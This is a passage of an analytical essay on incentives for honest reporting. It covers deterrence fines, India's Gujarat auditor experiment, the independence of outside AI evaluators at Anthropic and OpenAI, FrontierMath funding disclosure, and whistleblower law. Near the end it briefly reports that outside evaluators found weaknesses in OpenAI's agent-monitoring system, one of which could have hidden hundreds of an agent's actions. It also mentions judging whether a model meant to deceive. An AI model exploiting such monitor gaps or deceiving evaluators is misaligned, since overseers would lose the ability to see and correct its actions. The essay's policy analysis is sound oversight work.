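Raising the fine from $10 million to $40 million doesn't deter lying. It makes concealment worth its $5 million cost, which cuts the chance of detection from 25% to 5%. The fine would have to exceed $90 million to make honesty more profitable than lying. Making concealment harder may be cheaper. If a log-keeping rule raised the cost of concealment to $8 million, the $40 million fine would be enough.

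Some companies can't pay a large fine. A start-up with $5 million in assets can't lose more than $5 million, so with a 25% chance of detection no fine can deter it from a lie worth more than about $1.7 million. The regulator could require a deposit before launch, or rely on penalties that don't depend on wealth, such as withdrawing a licence.

Heavy fines also fall on honest companies when investigators make mistakes. If an honest company has a 5% chance of a wrongful fine, honesty becomes less rewarding, and a $1 million fine with a 25% chance of detection deters manipulation only when the gain is below about $267,000, instead of $333,000. Honest companies may respond by reporting everything, as Takáts's banks did, or by writing as vaguely as the rules allow.

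The people who write the reports may not share the company's interests either. Suppose a manager will get a $200,000 bonus if a model launches on time, and would lose a job worth $300,000 to her if anyone found out she had hidden a failed test. With a 25% chance of detection, hiding a failed test gains her $150,000 on average and costs her $75,000. Her employer might face a fine of $1.5 billion, but she wouldn't pay it. Her own loss would have to be at least $600,000 to deter her, which the company could arrange by holding back several years of bonuses until later checks had confirmed the results.

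Other employees have nothing to gain and make mistakes. The paralegal who filed Cruise's ten-day report had misunderstood a colleague's reply, and no penalty could have deterred that mistake. But a larger fine might have given Cruise a reason to have somebody review the report before he sent it.

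## Choosing, paying and protecting those who check

An auditor that relies on a company for its next contract may lose that contract by reporting the truth. The best evidence on how to fix this comes from a two-year field experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

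### Factories that hired their own auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent the results to the regulator. The system had strong safeguards on paper. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

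But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly chose 233 for a new system. The other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

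- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever it found.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Second, independent measurements like these are called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

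Near the end, the colleges also back-checked plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
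| Airborne particle readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors still reported far too many particle readings just under the limit. Back-checks ruled out the innocent causes that such a cluster can have.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new system than under the old one. Since the same firms reported more truthfully under a different contract, the improvement didn't come from attracting more honest firms. This suggests that a reader should ask about an evaluator's contract before its reputation.

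Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants had the most reason to clean up. The size of the effect is uncertain because it depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

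### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every plant in the new system got all of them, but there are hints about two. When pay for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old. That comparison is between years rather than randomly chosen groups, so something else might have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the old system became more accurate after a back-check of one of their clients.

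Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe a well-paid auditor. Without random assignment, auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. Without an adequate fee, even a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to take the measurements. This argument is persuasive, but it is not a result of the experiment. Anyone who copies only one part has no good basis for expecting an 80% improvement.

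### Who controls the AI evaluators

The same questions arise for AI evaluators: who selects them, who pays them, who grants them access, who may redact their reports, and who can end the arrangement.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of the non-profit evaluator METR office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access as roughly equivalent to that of the company's own risk assessors, except for customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question publicly without revealing the redacted material.

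OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The assessors work under different terms. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will report which requests OpenAI declined.

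Six companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 under the White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September, Reuters reported that month. California's laws of September 2026 instead provide for a registry of AI auditors and for independent verification. In the table, a dash marks a matter that a registry or a promise to hire an auditor doesn't settle by itself.

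| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | California's registry | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which can also approve individual staff | The state decides who is eligible | Each company |
| Who pays? | METR's donors | METR's donors for METR; Transluce charges no fee | – | Each company, presumably |
| Who grants access? | Anthropic | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | – | – |
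| Who may redact? | Anthropic, narrowly | OpenAI, for confidential information | – | – |
| Who can end it? | Anthropic, which made the commitment voluntarily | OpenAI, by not renewing short pilots | – | Each company, since the accord is voluntary |

A registry helps exclude incompetent auditors. But Gujarat certified its auditors and threatened to strike off dishonest ones, and they still reported 29% of readings falsely. To do better, California's registry would need back-checks or some other way of catching bad audits. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* says California still has to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem.

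### Access can replace money as the reward

METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on individuals, charities and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. That removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But an evaluator funded this way still needs companies to give it access, and a company can withdraw that access more easily than a plant in the Gujarat experiment could dismiss its auditor.

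Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit. But OpenAI selected METR and Transluce after both had published findings that embarrassed it, so companies don't always choose lenient evaluators.

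Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is closer to Gujarat's old system. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting the product. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Whether a firm that Anthropic pays meets that standard depends largely on how much of its income comes from Anthropic.

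### What an evaluator may publish

Companies have a legitimate reason to edit reports, since a detailed account of a safeguard can help people bypass it. But the same details may also be the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

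An evaluator's right to disclose redactions matters almost as much as the right to avoid them. Each company in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had some control over its confidential information, but METR could state that, except where noted, nothing redacted was important to its conclusions. Readers can learn something from whether a report includes such a statement.

A later project at OpenAI had no such protection. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent three weeks in July and August testing the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages, while the public got a broad summary. The researchers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted, so readers of the summary can't tell how much is missing.

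Conversations with staff are another weak point. Under terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

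According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI hasn't already approved. Employees who want to report a problem quietly probably won't approach Apollo on those terms. OpenAI told the broadcaster that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such projects, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

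### The benchmark that OpenAI paid for

Late disclosure of funding can damage trust in a result even if nobody has cheated. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without saying that OpenAI had funded it. Epoch added an acknowledgement to its paper on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role.

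Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said in January 2025 that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch. He said Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell its contributors. OpenAI could see many of the problems and solutions but had agreed verbally not to train on them. Epoch later clarified that OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, and that Epoch was withholding the solutions to 50 as a check.

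A set of 50 problems is a fairly weak check. For a model that scores about 25%, a gap of less than about 13 points between the 50 problems and the other 250 could easily be chance. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That version differed from the one announced in December, and OpenAI may have used more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the result doesn't show that OpenAI had trained on the answers.

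Epoch promised that, from the start, it would tell future contributors about funding and data access. In 2025 it added a harder set of 50 problems and withheld 20 of them from OpenAI. These changes help, but readers in December 2024 saw a striking score without knowing that the company being tested had paid for the test. Anyone relying on an evaluator can ask whether a contract prevents it from naming its funders or saying who has seen the questions.

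### Do independent checkers know too little and cost too much?

A company can reasonably object that outsiders don't understand its systems. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) find that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and not much time, all of which can make their results less reliable. The three researchers who studied the Hugging Face attack had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their admission that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (Mother Jones has an interest as well, since its publisher is suing OpenAI.)

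But these mostly result from the terms companies set, and more time and access would reduce them. Outsiders can also find what insiders have missed. The two researchers who tested OpenAI's monitoring found several new weaknesses in three weeks, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers haven't verified the fixes.

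The objection is stronger against random assignment. Gujarat's auditors all measured the same pollutants with standard equipment, so one could replace another. But few organisations can evaluate a frontier AI model, and a new team needs weeks to learn a company's systems. Companies also worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals, and Reuters reports that they have discussed barring staff embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. Rotating evaluators frequently would increase both the time spent learning systems and the risk of leaks.

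A regulator could instead assign an evaluator for several years and have a second team back-check its work. If the first team softened five findings to please the company, a second team that re-examines a random 20% of the findings has a 67% chance of picking at least one of them. The second team needs the original transcripts and test settings, but it doesn't need to understand the whole company. The two teams may still honestly disagree about whether a model meant to deceive anyone, so a mismatch between them is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false pollution reading.

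An independent evaluation needn't cost much more than a proper evaluation by a dependent evaluator. In Gujarat, the new fee was about $420 higher than the old price, but much of the increase paid for measurements that auditors should already have been taking. Paying AI evaluators from a common fund would change who pays them but need not raise the total. Back-checking a fifth of a set of tests would add perhaps a fifth to the cost of the set. The companies under the White House accord could afford this, while a small developer might need a subsidy or a narrower audit.

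### Which insiders the law protects

Employees know more than any outside evaluator, but they risk their jobs by speaking. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on the METR investigation. According to Mowshowitz, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, they may discourage other employees from talking to assessors.

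LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California protects any employee who reasonably believes that an employer has broken the law, for example by failing to report a critical safety incident or by making a false statement about catastrophic risk. Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents may also report a catastrophic danger even if no law has been broken. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel for reports, update them monthly and inform its board every quarter.

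| | Whom the law protects | What they can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees | Breaches of the law; for some safety staff, also catastrophic dangers | Contractors and outside evaluators; lesser dangers that break no law |
| European Union | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and some relatives | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Dangers that break no EU rule |
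| US federal law | Mainly people reporting particular offences, such as securities fraud or fraud against the government | Those offences | AI dangers that involve no such offence |

The gaps in California's whistleblower protections matter because the state's reporting duty is so narrow. A state official testified that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold for reporting, so an ordinary engineer would find it harder to argue that failing to report a similar event broke the law. Only some safety staff could rely on the second protection, and only for a danger that meets the law's catastrophe threshold. Winshell (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*).

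The exclusion of contractors and evaluators is a particular problem now that companies are bringing outside assessors into their offices. These assessors may see as much as an employee does without the same protection. A 2016 federal law grants immunity to people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government or a lawyer to report a suspected offence, but it doesn't stop a company from ending their contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect both employees and contractors who report serious AI dangers.

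Penalties for retaliation are also small. California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for a violation, which is unlikely to matter to a large developer. The employee can also sue for damages, which is likely to matter, and the employer must prove that it had other reasons for its actions.

### Paying people to speak

US securities law protects whistleblowers and also pays them 10% to 30% of the penalties when their information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. The False Claims Act similarly rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

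Rewards seem to encourage true reports. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government is a major customer and rewards are often available, compared with 14% in other industries. They found no sign of more frivolous lawsuits in health care. Health care differs from other industries in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that rewards caused the difference. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos provided stronger evidence in 2021, using court rulings that made rewards more or less attractive in different parts of the United States. Where rewards were more attractive, whistleblowers filed more cases, and the government joined a larger share of them. If the extra cases had mostly been false, that share should have fallen.

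Rewards can still attract low-quality reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Curl's bug bounty also attracted low-quality reports, even though it paid only for confirmed flaws. But anyone could send curl a report with almost no effort or risk, whereas an insider usually needs documents and risks their career.

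That risk discourages false reports as well as true ones, so removing it can make false reports profitable. Suppose a confirmed report earns $1 million, investigators confirm half of the true reports and 2% of the false ones, and speaking up costs an employee $300,000 in lost earnings. On average, a true report earns the employee $200,000 and a false one loses $280,000. If the law protects the employee completely, a false report earns $20,000 on average. Requiring the employee to spend $25,000 on preparing the evidence would make false reports unprofitable again, while a true report would still earn $475,000. The securities regulator's rule that anonymous applicants for a reward must have a lawyer works somewhat like this. A lawyer who works for a share of the reward has a reason to turn away weak cases.

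A reward based on a share of fines would give researchers little incentive to report problems under SB 53. Even 30% of the law's maximum $1 million fine is $300,000, which may be less than a senior AI researcher earns in a year. Many researchers also own shares in their employer that could lose value if they exposed a serious problem. EU law doesn't offer whistleblowers a share of fines, though 10% of a $1.5 billion fine under the EU's AI Act would be worth $150 million.
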